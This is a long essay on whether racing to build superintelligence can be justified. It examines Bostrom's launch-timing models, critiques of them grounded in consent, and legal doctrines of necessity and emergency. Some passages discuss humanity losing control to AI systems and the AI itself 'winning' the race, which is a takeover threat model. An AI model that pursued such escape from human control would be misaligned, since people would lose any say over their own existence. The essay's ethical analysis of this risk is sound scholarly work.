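x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀)

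Here m₀ and m₁ are the yearly risks of death, and q₀ and q₁ the quality of life, before and after a successful launch. If the 60 years would be twice as good as present life, the limit rises from 33 to 67 per cent. Both quality figures must be positive, so the formula leaves out any future worse than death. Several readers considered this a serious omission, because a few people in control of a superintelligence could keep everyone else in permanent servitude.

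The 97 per cent figure is also based on valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as next year. If people value each year 3 per cent less than the one before, which is Bostrom's middle assumption, the same calculation gives a limit of about 44 per cent.

Most people also don't value all extra years equally. Bostrom observes that few would accept a coin flip that doubled their remaining life on heads and killed them on tails. He accounts for this with a standard curve on which a life 35 times as long is worth only about 14 times as much, before any discounting. This adjustment alone lowers the limit to about 93 per cent.

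### When to launch

A heart patient can also postpone his operation in the hope of a safer method, at the risk of dying first. Bostrom applies the same trade-off to AI in his next model. During each year of delay, people have about a 2.5 per cent chance of dying from ordinary causes, while safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe by a fixed proportion. Waiting another year is worthwhile if the risk falls by more than the loss from deaths during the delay. Someone who dies during the delay loses the longer life only if the launch would have succeeded, so the loss is close to 2.5 percentage points when the launch is nearly safe, and about half that when the risk of catastrophe is 50 per cent.

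The best time to launch, for someone who wants only to maximize expected years of life, is when the remaining risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r),

where r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. If the risk is already below that level, they should launch at once. The table shows what this means if the risk starts at 50 per cent. The first two columns of results follow from the formula, and the last comes from the appendix to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

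| Yearly fall in risk | Best wait, no discounting | Risk at that launch | Best wait, 3% discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | 50% | Never launch |
| 0.1% | Launch now | 50% | 142 years |
| 1% | Launch now | 50% | 29 years |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% | 11.3 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.4% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% | 1.7 years |
| 99% | 1 year | 0.5% | 1 year |

Without discounting, an early launch is better if safety progress is very slow or very fast. If the risk falls by 1 per cent a year, waiting a year lowers it from 50 per cent to 49.5. That half-point gain is smaller than the loss of about 1.2 points from people dying in the meantime. If the risk falls by 90 per cent a year, the work is soon done and the wait is short. The longest waits are justified between these extremes, when progress is slow enough to take years but fast enough for the reduction in risk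 to outweigh the deaths.

But the case for launching early when progress is slow is sensitive to discounting. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, the centuries of extra life lose much of their value, while the danger of dying at launch counts almost as much as before. With 1 per cent safety progress, the best wait rises from zero to 29 years. Discounting can also favour an earlier launch if life afterwards would be much better than life now, because impatient people would want that better life sooner. Bostrom concludes that the best delays are usually modest, but someone who thinks the initial risk is high and safety progress is slow could use the same model to support a delay of decades.

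In his more elaborate models, Bostrom separates the time needed to develop the capability from any pause before general use. Until the system exists, safety researchers must study weaker ones and guess which of their methods will carry over. Once it exists, they can test it directly, and perhaps use it to speed up their own work. Bostrom expects weeks or months of very rapid safety progress, then about a year of slower but still fast progress, followed by diminishing returns. A month of waiting therefore improves safety most just after the system becomes available, and in some of his scenarios it is better to develop the system sooner so that this period starts earlier. His summary, "swift to harbor, slow to berth," means developing the capability quickly, then pausing for some months or a few years before deploying it widely.

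He also models safety tests during the pause. Developers launch soon if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. The tests in his model can identify a terrible system but can't reliably distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one. He stresses that testing helps only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

A close rival could make this pause impossible. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to use up its lead on extra precautions, partly because such a pause ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But when he wrote the paper, he thought it was unclear who was ahead and estimated any lead at a few months. The race argument and the fatal-condition argument both favour speed at first, but someone who relies on both has to explain how a developer with a close rival would have time to pause.

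Bostrom also worries that a badly designed moratorium might move the work to less scrupulous developers or into secret military programmes, or become a permanent ban. He says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

### What the calculation leaves out

Bostrom posted the paper on an online forum and answered some of the criticism there. Many readers objected that it left out future generations. One pointed out that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality, and humanity might well have died out long ago. Others said that even people alive today care about more than how long they live, since they want their children to be happy and don't want the world to end.

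Bostrom replied that he did not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but thought it might be part of a more plausible view and was worth examining separately. He added that governments behave more as if they serve existing citizens than everyone who might ever live. People who want a later launch for their children's sake may also want an earlier one for their parents' sake. He conceded that he had set aside the wish that the world not end.

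Even a modest concern for later generations would justify a much longer wait. One reader reworked the model for people willing to give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for those generations. Suppose the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 5 per cent a year. People who want only to maximize their own expected years should launch after about nine years, when the risk is 32 per cent, and could then expect 774 years on average. If they accepted a tenth less, they could wait about 22 years, when the risk would be about 16 per cent.

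Other readers complained that Bostrom underrated ways of extending life without superintelligence, though the paper does consider them. If people became confident that medicine would cut the rate of age-related decline by 90 per cent within five years, Bostrom thinks it might make sense to delay the launch for 50 years, because most people could expect to live that long. But he doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, although he estimates or varies almost everything else. In the discussion he agreed that progress in longevity medicine, or in cryonics (preserving people after death in the hope of reviving them), would justify a longer wait, but he noted that longevity research had been slow and that hardly anyone signs up for cryonics. He also thought less powerful AI might speed up the medical research, which he saw as another reason for any pause to come late. These doubts are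 reasonable, but a doctor who recommended a dangerous operation would have to say more about the chances of the safer treatment.

A third objection started from a footnote in which Bostrom says that the risk of doom could stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies at launch. One reader pointed out that the simplest model then treats a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone as equivalent to certainly killing 97 per cent of people so that the other 3 per cent can live for 1,400 years. Almost everybody would find the second option monstrous. Yet anyone who cares at all about future generations should think the first is worse, because the second leaves survivors who can have descendants.

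Bostrom answered that he had never called a 97 per cent risk acceptable. His simple model shows only that launching raises life expectancy at risks up to that level, and his later models add considerations such as the declining value of extra years. He also suggested that killing a random part of the population might differ morally from allowing technology to progress, even if the numbers were identical. He added that some people care about equal outcomes as well as equal chances, and that a lottery would leave outcomes radically unequal.

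Bostrom is right about what the simple model claims, but the reader pointed out that the later models have the same problem with smaller numbers. In the example above, the model would treat a 32 per cent risk of killing everyone the same as killing 32 per cent of people for certain. Bostrom's appeal to the difference between killing people and allowing progress is more promising, but the calculation doesn't include that difference. The appeal also applies better to a government that declines to ban AI than to a company that builds and launches the system. Anyone who relies on it has already accepted that a gain in average life expectancy doesn't settle what one may do to people.

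### Informing the patient and answering for him

*Full speed ahead!*, by the mathematician Olle Häggström, is a sharper response. Häggström credits Bostrom with a major influence on his thinking about AI, and was dismayed that a leading advocate of reducing existential risk had argued mostly for hurrying. He calls the paper's restriction to existing people "a kind of deniability clause" because it lets Bostrom say he was only working out what one perspective implies. Häggström still holds him responsible for choosing to publish that analysis first and leaving future generations for later.

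Häggström also doubts that the models describe what living people want. He suggests that an average person would probably think it crazy to be asked what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000. Launching anyway, on the grounds that such people misunderstand their own interests, would be a kind of paternalism he can't accept. He complains that Bostrom writes "not a word about consent". Requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, which Häggström thinks may be too much to ask, but he wants the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population.

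His prediction of what people would say is a guess, and a majority vote would not be informed consent in the medical sense, since one patient's agreement doesn't cover another. But the criticism about consent is fair, because the heart patient in Bostrom's comparison decides whether to have surgery, and nobody in the models has that choice.

Another critic in the forum discussion made a similar point, saying that the analysis treated the timing of the operation as a social planner's decision and left out the patient's preferences. Bostrom disagreed, writing that in the surgery example "the patient presumably gets to make the final decision", and that one may still want to analyse the trade-offs to inform that choice. For AI, he thought one could study the consequences of different choices without settling who ought to choose. He expected the actual decision to come from processes that were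 not the most legitimate, so the practical question was how people might improve the outcome at the margin.

This reply substantially narrows what the paper can justify. A surgeon may tell a patient that bypass surgery would probably add ten years to his life, and the patient may still refuse because he wants to be sure of seeing his daughter's wedding next month. The surgeon's figures can be correct and help the patient decide, but they don't entitle the surgeon to operate. On Bostrom's own account, his models likewise inform a decision without authorizing it. A developer who cited the 97 per cent result as permission to launch would be substituting a calculation for consent. Bostrom agreed with his critic that people might well quote the paper loosely in support of acceleration.

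Bostrom says that whether the heart patient should have surgery depends partly on his tolerance for risk and on how much he discounts future years, so the calculation can't be finished without knowing both. A surgeon can find them out by talking to him, but Bostrom has to choose the values in his models himself. Discounting at 3 per cent is enough to lower the limit from 97 per cent to 44.

Bostrom argues that very old people value staying alive, citing a study by Tsevat, Dawson and colleagues (1998) of hospital patients aged 80 and over. More than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The people who made decisions on their behalf systematically underestimated how reluctant they were to give up time, so doctors should ask the patient when they can.

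People also differ in what they stand to gain. Suppose success would add 20 years to everyone's life. A 20-year-old who expects to live 60 more years gains on average only if the risk is below 25 per cent, whereas an 80-year-old who expects eight more gains at any risk below about 71 per cent. Bostrom recognises this conflict. He says that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want an earlier launch than people who are healthy and comfortable, and that a policy giving extra weight to the worst off would favour more speed. Heart patients with different prospects can each decide whether to have surgery, but a launch exposes everyone at once, including people who stand to lose on average.

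### Whether a slow illness is an emergency

Ageing is life-threatening, and nobody has a satisfactory treatment for it. But the emergency research exception also applies only when researchers cannot feasibly get consent, and Bostrom's heart patient would not qualify. He is conscious and has months to live, so his doctors can explain the operation and wait for his answer. Researchers comparing two ways of performing it could also identify likely patients in advance and ask for their consent. He might qualify later if his heart stopped in the street, because he would be unconscious with only minutes left, even though his disease would be no more fatal than before.

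Humanity, as Bostrom describes it, is like the man before his heart stops. The average person has 40 years left, and most adults can understand a question about AI and answer it. Nobody has to guess who will be exposed, because everyone will be.

A defender could answer that the average is misleading. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people would die during a year spent asking for permission, and for them the delay is as final as it is for a man in cardiac arrest. Anyone who wants to ask the public should admit that this is a serious harm. But asking causes those deaths only if a system that would prevent them is ready and is held back until the public answers. Bostrom assumes that the capability doesn't exist yet and often favours a pause once it does, so much of the asking could happen while development and testing continued.

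Medicine doesn't treat deaths during a delay as a reason to skip consent. People die of cancer every day while researchers recruit volunteers for drug trials, and faster recruitment might save some later patients, but researchers must still ask every volunteer who is able to answer. A woman with a week to live may have good reason to accept a desperate treatment, and her doctors can ask her if she is conscious. Her consent would cover the risk to her own life, but launching an AI system for her sake would also put her grandchildren at risk.

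## The case that no one may take this risk without permission

Critics of the AI race often complain that nobody asked the public. They may mean that each person has a right to refuse a lethal risk, as a heart patient may refuse surgery, or that a decision this large belongs to the public as a whole and not to a few companies. These claims are easy to confuse, but they conflict, because the first lets one person's refusal stop a project, while the second lets the project go ahead over the objections of those who lost the vote.

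### A gamble nobody agreed to

Stuart Russell, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, said on the podcast The Diary Of A CEO that people are developing the technology "without our permission". Even by their own estimates, he said, the chance of extinction is worse than in Russian roulette. In February 2026 he said that governments that let private companies play Russian roulette with every human being were guilty of "a total dereliction of duty", according to AFP's *AI 'arms race' risks human extinction, warns top computing expert*. In September a safety researcher leaving Anthropic accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives", as Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reported.

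Russell accepts much of the race argument's description of the industry. He told AFP he believed the head of each main AI company wanted to stop, but that investors would dismiss anyone who stopped alone. Bove (2026), in *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*, adds that competitors would quickly take the company's place. Russell concludes that governments must restrain all the companies together, whereas under the race argument a careful company may carry on.

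He also compares AI with nuclear power. European plants must keep the risk of failure below one in 10 million a year, while some AI companies publicly put the risk of extinction at 10 to 20 per cent and some of their engineers have privately told him 60 or 70 per cent. Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026) quotes his conclusion that the industry is "off by a factor of 10 to 50 million". His arithmetic looks wrong, because a 10 per cent risk is one million times the nuclear limit and a 70 per cent risk is seven million times. He is also comparing a yearly limit with a risk that has no stated period. The gap is still enormous if the estimates are roughly right, but they are guesses. Sarah Erfani of the University of Melbourne, who sat on the same panel, told Mint that she did not expect "doom and gloom in the next five years". Her doubts don't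 help someone defending the race argument, because that argument accepts that AI is dangerous.

Russell's proposed alternatives don't require each person's permission. In September 2026 he called for "non-negotiable preconditions" that an AI system must meet before release, like those for aeroplanes and medicines, according to NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*. Aviation regulators require evidence that a crash is very unlikely, but they don't ask permission from each person living under a flight path, even though those people, unlike passengers, haven't chosen the risk. In an interview with Handelsblatt (2026), Russell also asked for broad public acceptance, which doesn't require everyone to agree. He said AI that matches people in every respect should exist only once its makers know how to make it safe in a way that convinces scientists and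 that the public broadly accepts.

Häggström (2025) makes a more careful version of the complaint in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*. In the paper's example, you are in a taxi with your two closest relatives when a canal bridge begins to lift. The driver asks whether he should try to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent risk of a crash that kills all four of you, and you say no.

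Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was about to release a model called GPT-5. Nobody could reliably estimate the risk of releasing it. The model might do much more good than saving five minutes, but it might also endanger eight billion people instead of four. Unlike Altman, the driver asked for permission. Häggström thinks all these differences give Altman more reason for restraint than the driver has. This is less obvious for the higher stakes, because a bigger benefit is normally a reason to accept more risk.

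OpenAI released GPT-5 that same month, and no catastrophe followed. This doesn't answer the objection, because a driver who lands safely on the other side has still gambled with his passengers' lives. Häggström makes the point with the first atomic bomb test, in 1945. Some of the physicists had wondered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The three who studied the question thought it very unlikely, but wrote that further work was "highly desirable". The people who went ahead with the test did not know, as we now do, that the atmosphere could not have ignited.

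Häggström would not object to a release with a 10⁻³⁰ chance of ending civilization, since he thinks a person runs a greater risk of setting off a global catastrophe by crossing a street. At one in a million, the expected death toll is 8,000 of the world's eight billion people, though he distrusts calculations that multiply tiny probabilities by huge losses. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed the name "Faust parameter" for the highest risk of extinction a person would accept for the sake of AI. He put his own at 2 per cent, because so much else threatens humanity and AI might save us from it. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately. If every release carried an independent 2 per cent risk, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases.

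Aaronson intends the figure as an individual judgement, which makes it awkward to require everyone's permission. He may accept 2 per cent while his neighbour may accept nothing above one in a million, yet both will face the same risk. A developer can respect both limits only by meeting the stricter one, so if all eight billion people had to give permission, the most cautious person would set the limit for everyone.

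### Why everyone cannot have a veto

Häggström draws on the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson to state this problem as a dilemma. Suppose a city wants to build a tram line, which will cause a few accidents along its route. If every resident can veto the line, a single refusal would stop it, as it would almost any road, factory or power station. If residents can't veto it, Hansson thinks their part in the decision shouldn't be called informed consent, because the arrangement "leaves individuals without the right to opt out". Hospitals can give each patient a veto because one patient's refusal doesn't prevent the next from accepting.

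Hansson also objected that consent is a response to a ready-made proposal. He thought people affected by a large project should take part in the whole decision, including the search for alternatives. If the public could choose only between a careful developer and a careless one, it could not reject both.

Häggström accepts the dilemma and concludes that the medical idea of informed consent doesn't suit engineering projects that affect a whole society. He thinks AI companies still need "democratically legitimate collective consent", both because of the risk of extinction and because even a successful project would disrupt every sector of the labour market and transform the rest of society. He wants elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it. He says we have none of this at present, although he believes polls show a silent majority in the West for slowing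 down.

However, the risk would extend beyond any country that voted to take it. If American voters chose to race after a long and well-informed campaign, people in Nigeria and Indonesia would face the danger without having had a vote. No existing election could deliver the worldwide majority that Häggström asked for in his reply to Bostrom.

### What could count as the public's agreement

Philosophers have already met this problem in geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate to counter global warming. Nobody can opt out of a change to the climate. Wong's *Consenting to Geoengineering* distinguishes the legitimacy of such a decision from the moral justification owed to each person it puts at risk of serious harm. A vote might make the decision legitimate without providing that justification. For example, a town could follow proper procedure in voting to store toxic waste beside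 one family's house and still owe that family a justification beyond the result of the vote. With AI, the voters would at least share the danger, although the old and the young would not gain equally from success.

Wong focuses on legitimacy and examines three kinds of consent that might provide it. Explicit consent is each person's actual agreement. Nobody could collect it from everyone a climate project affects, and people not yet born can't give it. It is also unclear how anyone could inform people properly when the scientists are deeply uncertain.

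Implied consent is consent that an observer infers from people's behaviour in similar situations, such as their acceptance of a comparably risky technology or their choices as consumers. An AI company's many users are weak evidence of it, because someone who pays for a chatbot to draft letters has not accepted a chance of extinction, and people who never use one face the same danger. Erfani told Mint that people adopt AI systems without understanding their impact, which weakens the inference further. Wong adds that relying on implied consent gives power to experts, who could infer everyone else's consent from their own view of which risks are alike.

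Hypothetical consent is what people would agree to under suitable conditions. The race argument fits this model best, since a developer can say that any sensible person would prefer a smaller risk of catastrophe to a larger one. The standard objection, which Wong discusses, is that people have not actually agreed. If the reasons for the choice are good enough to justify it, the appeal to consent adds nothing. Wong also doubts that people with incompatible ideas of a good life would all make the same choice about a technology that might change the conditions of human life.

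Wong thinks the choice of consent model depends on the political order a person favours, so he doesn't recommend one for every case. People who want citizens to take part directly in decisions will tend to insist on explicit consent. Supporters of representative government may be satisfied if people would accept the institutions that decide. Wong describes how Morrow, Kopp and Oppenheimer first asked for informed consent in geoengineering research and later asked for political legitimacy instead. On their later view, political institutions may decide if they represent everyone affected and respect people's moral rights. An AI company's board clearly doesn't qualify, and an elected government represents only some of the people at risk.

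Both Wong and Häggström cite the philosopher Jukka Varelius, who has examined whether a group can give informed consent collectively. If it can, there is a middle option in Hansson's dilemma, because the group would hold the veto rather than each member. Wong thinks collective consent could be a welcome addition to the debate but calls it controversial, particularly over what would justify it. The problem is clearest for someone in the minority. If a village council approves a drug trial, a villager who objects can still refuse the drug, because researchers must ask him before giving it to him. But if the council approves a dam, he has to live beside it even if he objects. Humanity also has no council that could agree on its behalf.

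### What the race argument would need instead

In emergency medicine, the research exception lifts a duty to get each patient's consent. If Hansson and Häggström are right, AI developers have no duty to ask every person on earth for consent, so they don't need an emergency to excuse them from it. The race argument then no longer needs the premise that asking everyone would take too long.

The developer would still need a collective mandate, and its best excuse for skipping individual consent doesn't apply there. Nobody could collect eight billion informed answers before a rival finished its model, but a legislature can debate a bill and vote on it within months, or within days if its members are frightened enough. A mandate from the whole world would be much harder to get, so a defender might reasonably claim that only a national one is feasible, but then the developer should at least seek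 that.

Some defenders will say that governments have already given permission. Elected leaders have heard the warnings and let the companies continue, and President Trump openly wants to win the race. Representative government often works this way, since citizens don't vote on every weapon or power station. Critics who have given up the idea of an individual veto can't object that they personally never agreed, but they can reply that Trump, who calls the warnings a hoax, can hardly have accepted on the public's behalf a risk that he denies. Russell told NDTV that companies were in effect warning governments that their plans would quite likely kill everyone and asking to be stopped, and that governments were responding with offers of tax breaks. If that is even roughly fair, governments are encouraging the companies, but no one has asked voters whether to take the risk.

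Urgency can sometimes excuse the lack of a specific mandate. A fire chief may have a row of houses pulled down to stop a fire without asking the owners or holding a vote. But legislators gave her that power in advance and limited it, and she has to answer for how she uses it. An AI company that declares an emergency is acting on authority it gave itself. Anthropic's 2023 clause on extreme emergencies partly met this objection by promising to consult governments.

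A fire chief has to answer for the decision afterwards, and a patient who survives an emergency trial can at least complain and leave it. Neither safeguard has an equivalent if the AI gamble goes wrong. Russell told Handelsblatt that if people build systems more powerful than themselves without being able to control them, they will lose any say over their own existence, as chimpanzees have in relation to humans. After that, or after extinction, nobody could hold the developer to account. So a developer who acts first and promises to seek approval later can keep that promise only if the gamble succeeds.

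In the geoengineering debate, Pacaol and Tumulak (2026) defend a different excuse for overriding a refusal. *Earned Consent* argues that a refusal can be overridden when it comes from the main contributors to the emissions behind the climate crisis. On this principle, an island state threatened by rising seas might be entitled to cool the planet over the objections of the largest polluters. The island's urgency is not enough by itself, because it is the polluters' responsibility that weakens their right to refuse. Most people whom AI endangers did nothing to start the race, so the principle does not permit developers to override them. It could even weaken a leading developer's right to refuse limits.

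### Ordinary risks and the deaths from waiting

Defenders of fast development reply to both kinds of critic that every major technology puts strangers at risk without asking them. Cars kill pedestrians who have never owned one, and aeroplanes occasionally crash into houses. Hardly anyone voted on whether to allow the car or the internet, and if every invention had needed a mandate, people today would be poorer and die younger. A delay or ban would also be imposed on people without their consent, since those who die of diseases that AI might have cured never agreed to wait for a vote. Defenders conclude that because no option has everybody's consent, the lack of it can't be an objection to only one option.

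The point about ordinary technologies is weaker than it appears, because societies don't let the people who profit from those technologies decide how much risk is acceptable. Legislatures and regulators set speed limits and decide when an aircraft may fly, which is close to the collective mandate that Häggström asks for. They can also tighten the rules after a bad year for accidents, which would be impossible after extinction.

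Hansson holds that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk, but that this right can give way if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. This principle explains why people may impose everyday risks on one another. Drivers, for example, endanger one another, but in return they all get to travel. A defender of AI development could argue that it belongs to such a system because everyone might gain from the cures it produces. The defender would then have to show that the benefits will reach the people who bear the risk, and that they are large enough to make accepting a chance of catastrophe worthwhile for each of them.

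The deaths from waiting are harder to dismiss. The encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics* explains that the usual method of maximizing expected benefit makes no moral distinction between taking a risk yourself for some gain and imposing it on someone else. Simply weighing the deaths from delay against the deaths from a failed launch ignores that distinction too. Medicine does recognize it. Doctors let patients die when nobody has agreed to donate a kidney, although they could save many of them by taking kidneys from healthy people by force.

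But a ban on AI stops people who are trying to rescue the sick, which goes further than declining to rescue them. A government that forbade transplants from willing donors would need a strong justification, and supporters of a ban on AI likewise need a mandate of their own. Häggström, who calls for "fierce regulation" and binding international agreements, can't assume he has one. His position is still stronger than the developer's in one respect, because the developer, unlike a surgeon with a willing donor, is risking the lives of people who have not volunteered.

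## Whether the danger exists apart from the race itself

Researchers may use the emergency exception only on patients whose lives are already in danger. The man at the bus stop would have gone into cardiac arrest even if nobody had planned a trial. The regulation doesn't require that the researchers had no part in causing the emergency, presumably because its drafters didn't imagine that they might.

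One way to check whether a danger exists apart from a proposed remedy is to ask what would happen if everyone offering the remedy stopped. In the medical emergency, the man would die. But if every company and state building frontier AI stopped, most of the danger cited in the race argument would go away, though criminals could still misuse existing models. If only one company stopped, the danger would remain because its rivals would carry on. From the public's point of view, though, the companies as a group are offering protection from a danger they are also causing.

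The fatal-condition argument doesn't have this problem, since people would age and die even without computers. A hospital that wants AI to find flaws in its software before a hostile state does also avoids it, because the hospital didn't create the threat. The problem is worst for a developer whose aim is to finish first, because if it can't control what it builds, finishing would cause the harm. TIME's essay points out that a country could at least win an ordinary arms race, but that the winner of this one may be the AI itself.

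### Pleading a necessity you helped to create

International law has its own emergency excuse, called necessity. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, defined it in Article 25 of the articles on state responsibility (2001). A state may break an obligation if that is the only way to protect an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril. The breach must not seriously impair an essential interest of the states owed the obligation, or of the international community as a whole. Under Article 25(2)(b), a state cannot plead necessity if it "has contributed to the situation of necessity". Diamond, who examines the rule in relation to pandemics, calls this condition noncontribution. The Commission explained that a contribution rules out the plea only if it is substantial, not incidental or peripheral.

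The International Court of Justice applied an earlier draft of the rule in 1997, in a dispute over the Danube. Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed in 1977 to build a system of dams and locks at Gabčíkovo and Nagymaros. In 1989 Hungary suspended and then abandoned much of its share of the work. It said the project endangered Budapest's drinking water and the wildlife of the river plain.

The court accepted that a state may plead necessity and that Hungary's environment was an essential interest. But it found the perils too uncertain and distant, and "mere apprehension" of a possible peril was not enough. Hungary also had other options, such as treating the river water, even if they cost more. And it couldn't have relied on a genuine necessity anyway, because it had "helped, by act or omission to bring it about". Hungary had signed the treaty after many scientific studies, asked in 1983 for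 the work to go more slowly, asked in 1989 for it to go faster, and stopped work three months later. The court added that a state is not the sole judge of whether it faces a necessity.

Hungary wanted to stop a dangerous project, whereas AI developers want to continue one, so the facts differ greatly even if the reasoning carries over. Defenders of racing can still draw some support from the judgment, because the court allowed that a distant peril can count as imminent once someone has established that it is certain and inevitable. A rival's system three years away could therefore qualify, but only on evidence much stronger than a forecast.

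The Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal law, is more lenient. Section 3.02 allows a person to commit an otherwise criminal act to avoid a greater evil. Under section 3.02(2), which the encyclopedia article *Justification* reproduces, a person who was reckless or negligent in bringing about the situation loses this defence only against charges for which recklessness or negligence is enough to convict. Suppose a careless camper starts a fire that spreads towards a village, and he burns down a farmer's barn to stop it. He may still plead necessity to a charge of deliberately destroying the barn, but not to a charge of recklessly starting a dangerous fire. The same limit applies to someone who was careless in judging that the act was necessary.

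The Code has less legal force than its reputation suggests. Hoffheimer found in *Codifying Necessity* that the federal government and most states had refused to enact any version of the defence, and he calls the Code's version "bad law almost everywhere". The *Maine Revised Statutes* contain much the same bar as the Code on people who caused their own emergency. New York goes further and requires that the situation arose through no fault of the person pleading necessity.

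Even so, it can be right to act in an emergency of one's own making. The camper who started the fire should burn the barn, since the village would otherwise be lost, but the emergency doesn't excuse him for starting the fire. A developer who helped create the race might likewise be right to continue now, if continuing really makes people safer, and still be responsible for the danger.

How much these rules count against a developer depends on its history. A company that has led the field for years, while rivals copied its products and raised money by promising to catch up, has plainly contributed substantially to the race, so it would fail the condition in Article 25. It would also look rather like Hungary, because it knew of the danger when it began and then asked for more speed. Under the Model Penal Code, the company couldn't plead necessity against a charge of recklessly endangering people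 if it had consciously ignored a serious risk that its releases would start a race.

A late entrant has a better case. If three companies were already racing when it was founded, it initially added little to the race. But according to the race argument, a careful developer lowers the total risk by competing at the frontier, and once it competes there, its rivals are racing against it too. If it has enough influence there to make the world safer, it has almost certainly contributed to the race. It would also have joined knowingly, as Hungary did. If it joined because it carelessly overestimated how reckless the others were, the Model Penal Code would limit its defence for that reason as well.

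Article 25 applies most directly to states. If a rival launches a secret crash programme after refusing reasonable limits, a state that offered those limits has not contributed to the danger. A state that has spent years promising to win and turning down talks has a weaker plea. US restrictions on exports of advanced chips to China, in place since 2022, are harder to classify because they could slow a race or convince Beijing that it is in one. The Model Penal Code applies to individuals, but its test for carelessness is also a fair one for officials, who might start a race because of bad intelligence about a rival.

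Even a state that did nothing to start the race would struggle to meet the rest of Article 25's requirements, since a serious chance of human extinction impairs the essential interests of every other country. Similarly, international law lets the captain of a ship in distress enter a foreign port without permission to save his crew, but not if doing so is likely to create a comparable or greater peril. The Commission's example was a damaged nuclear submarine that might contaminate the port where it seeks refuge.

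### Whether anyone in particular made the race

Developers can reply that no single actor made the race. DeepMind was already working on general AI when Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015, partly because they did not want Google, DeepMind's owner, to develop it alone. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 to take more care over safety. Musk, by then a fierce critic of OpenAI, started xAI in 2023. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI could each truthfully say that others were already at work when they started.

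The companies could all be telling the truth and still together make up a large part of the race. Parfit's point that acts can be harmful together even if none is harmful alone applies here. The history also raises a practical worry, since each new company was supposed to remedy the ones before it, and each became a competitor that the next cited as a reason to start. If founding a safer rival tends to produce another rival, a founder should count that as a reason against joining.

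The reply does show that some companies can be much less to blame than others. A company that asked for binding limits, offered to stop if others did, and built its system only after those efforts failed has a better excuse than one that lobbied against every restriction. Outsiders can check this by looking at what a company told legislators and offered its competitors.

### The climate emergency argument

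Philosophers have debated much the same excuse for geoengineering research. In 2006 Paul Crutzen, an atmospheric chemist and Nobel laureate, urged scientists to study spraying sulphate particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. He thought cutting emissions was a much better policy, but had lost hope that governments would cut them enough. Gardiner (2010), in *Is “Arming the Future” with Geoengineering Really the Lesser Evil?*, reconstructs the argument as follows. If governments keep failing, people may one day have to choose between a climate catastrophe and geoengineering. Both are bad, but geoengineering is less bad, and nobody will be able to choose it unless research begins now.

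The race argument is close to the one Gardiner distrusts, with an agreement between AI developers in place of emission cuts. He distrusts that argument partly because of who makes it. People in rich countries have an interest in believing that they needn't cut their emissions, so they are prone to what he calls moral corruption, bending moral language to suit themselves. An AI company that would make billions from racing has at least as much reason to distrust its own conclusions.

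Gardiner also thinks it matters whether people are preparing for an emergency that happens to them or one they will cause by failing in their duties. According to the course notes *Stephen Gardner*, he argues that those who put others in a bad situation usually owe them more than an evil way out, and should help find better alternatives, such as clean energy that is ready for rapid use. For AI developers, the equivalent would be to work on the agreements and inspections that might end the race, and not only on their next model.

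Freiman (2022) replies in *Picking Our Poison* that if the choice really is between catastrophe and a less harmful intervention, we ought to intervene. He adds that those who intervene may not be to blame for the original failure, since they may have campaigned for emission cuts, foreseen that they would lose, and prepared a backup. That is a reasonable defence of a climate scientist, and perhaps of a late entrant to the AI race with a good record. But it depends on the choice being forced, which critics of the race deny. Freiman also mentions Eric Mack's example of a freezing hiker who may break into an empty cabin but must compensate its owner afterwards. Hungary accepted a similar duty to compensate Czechoslovakia. A developer could compensate people for a stolen password or a damaged power grid, but not for extinction.

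Climate scientists have made a different criticism, that the remedy doesn't fit the emergency. Sillmann, Lenton and colleagues (2015), in *Climate emergencies do not justify engineering the climate*, examined tipping points, at which part of the climate system shifts to a new state. Large ice sheets change too slowly to give a reliable warning, and by the time anyone notices the shift, cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight may not reverse it. A monsoon can shift quickly, but only in one region, whereas reflecting sunlight affects the whole planet and might make rainfall in that region worse. To decide how much to cool the planet, governments would also have to use the computer models that had failed to predict the emergency. Horton (2015), in *The emergency framing of solar geoengineering*, calls the evidence for such climate emergencies "contested and unsettled".

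Sillmann and colleagues conclude that people can only declare an emergency, not discover one, because they have to decide what counts as one and who may say so. As a general claim this goes too far, since a stopped heart is an emergency whether or not anyone declares it. The claim is more persuasive for situations that build up over years and that experts interpret differently, such as the AI race. Sillmann and colleagues also worry that declaring an emergency suspends ordinary politics, and they liken geoengineering to pre-emptive war when it is used against an emergency that hasn't happened yet.

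Hamilton (2012), in *Ethical anxieties about geoengineering*, distinguishes two reasons for developing geoengineering. One is to buy time until clean energy gets cheaper, in which case governments would use it as soon as it was ready. The other is to have it available in case a catastrophe approaches. An AI developer who appeals to a possible emergency is giving the second kind of reason, which so far supports preparing a defence but not releasing each new model as soon as it can be sold.

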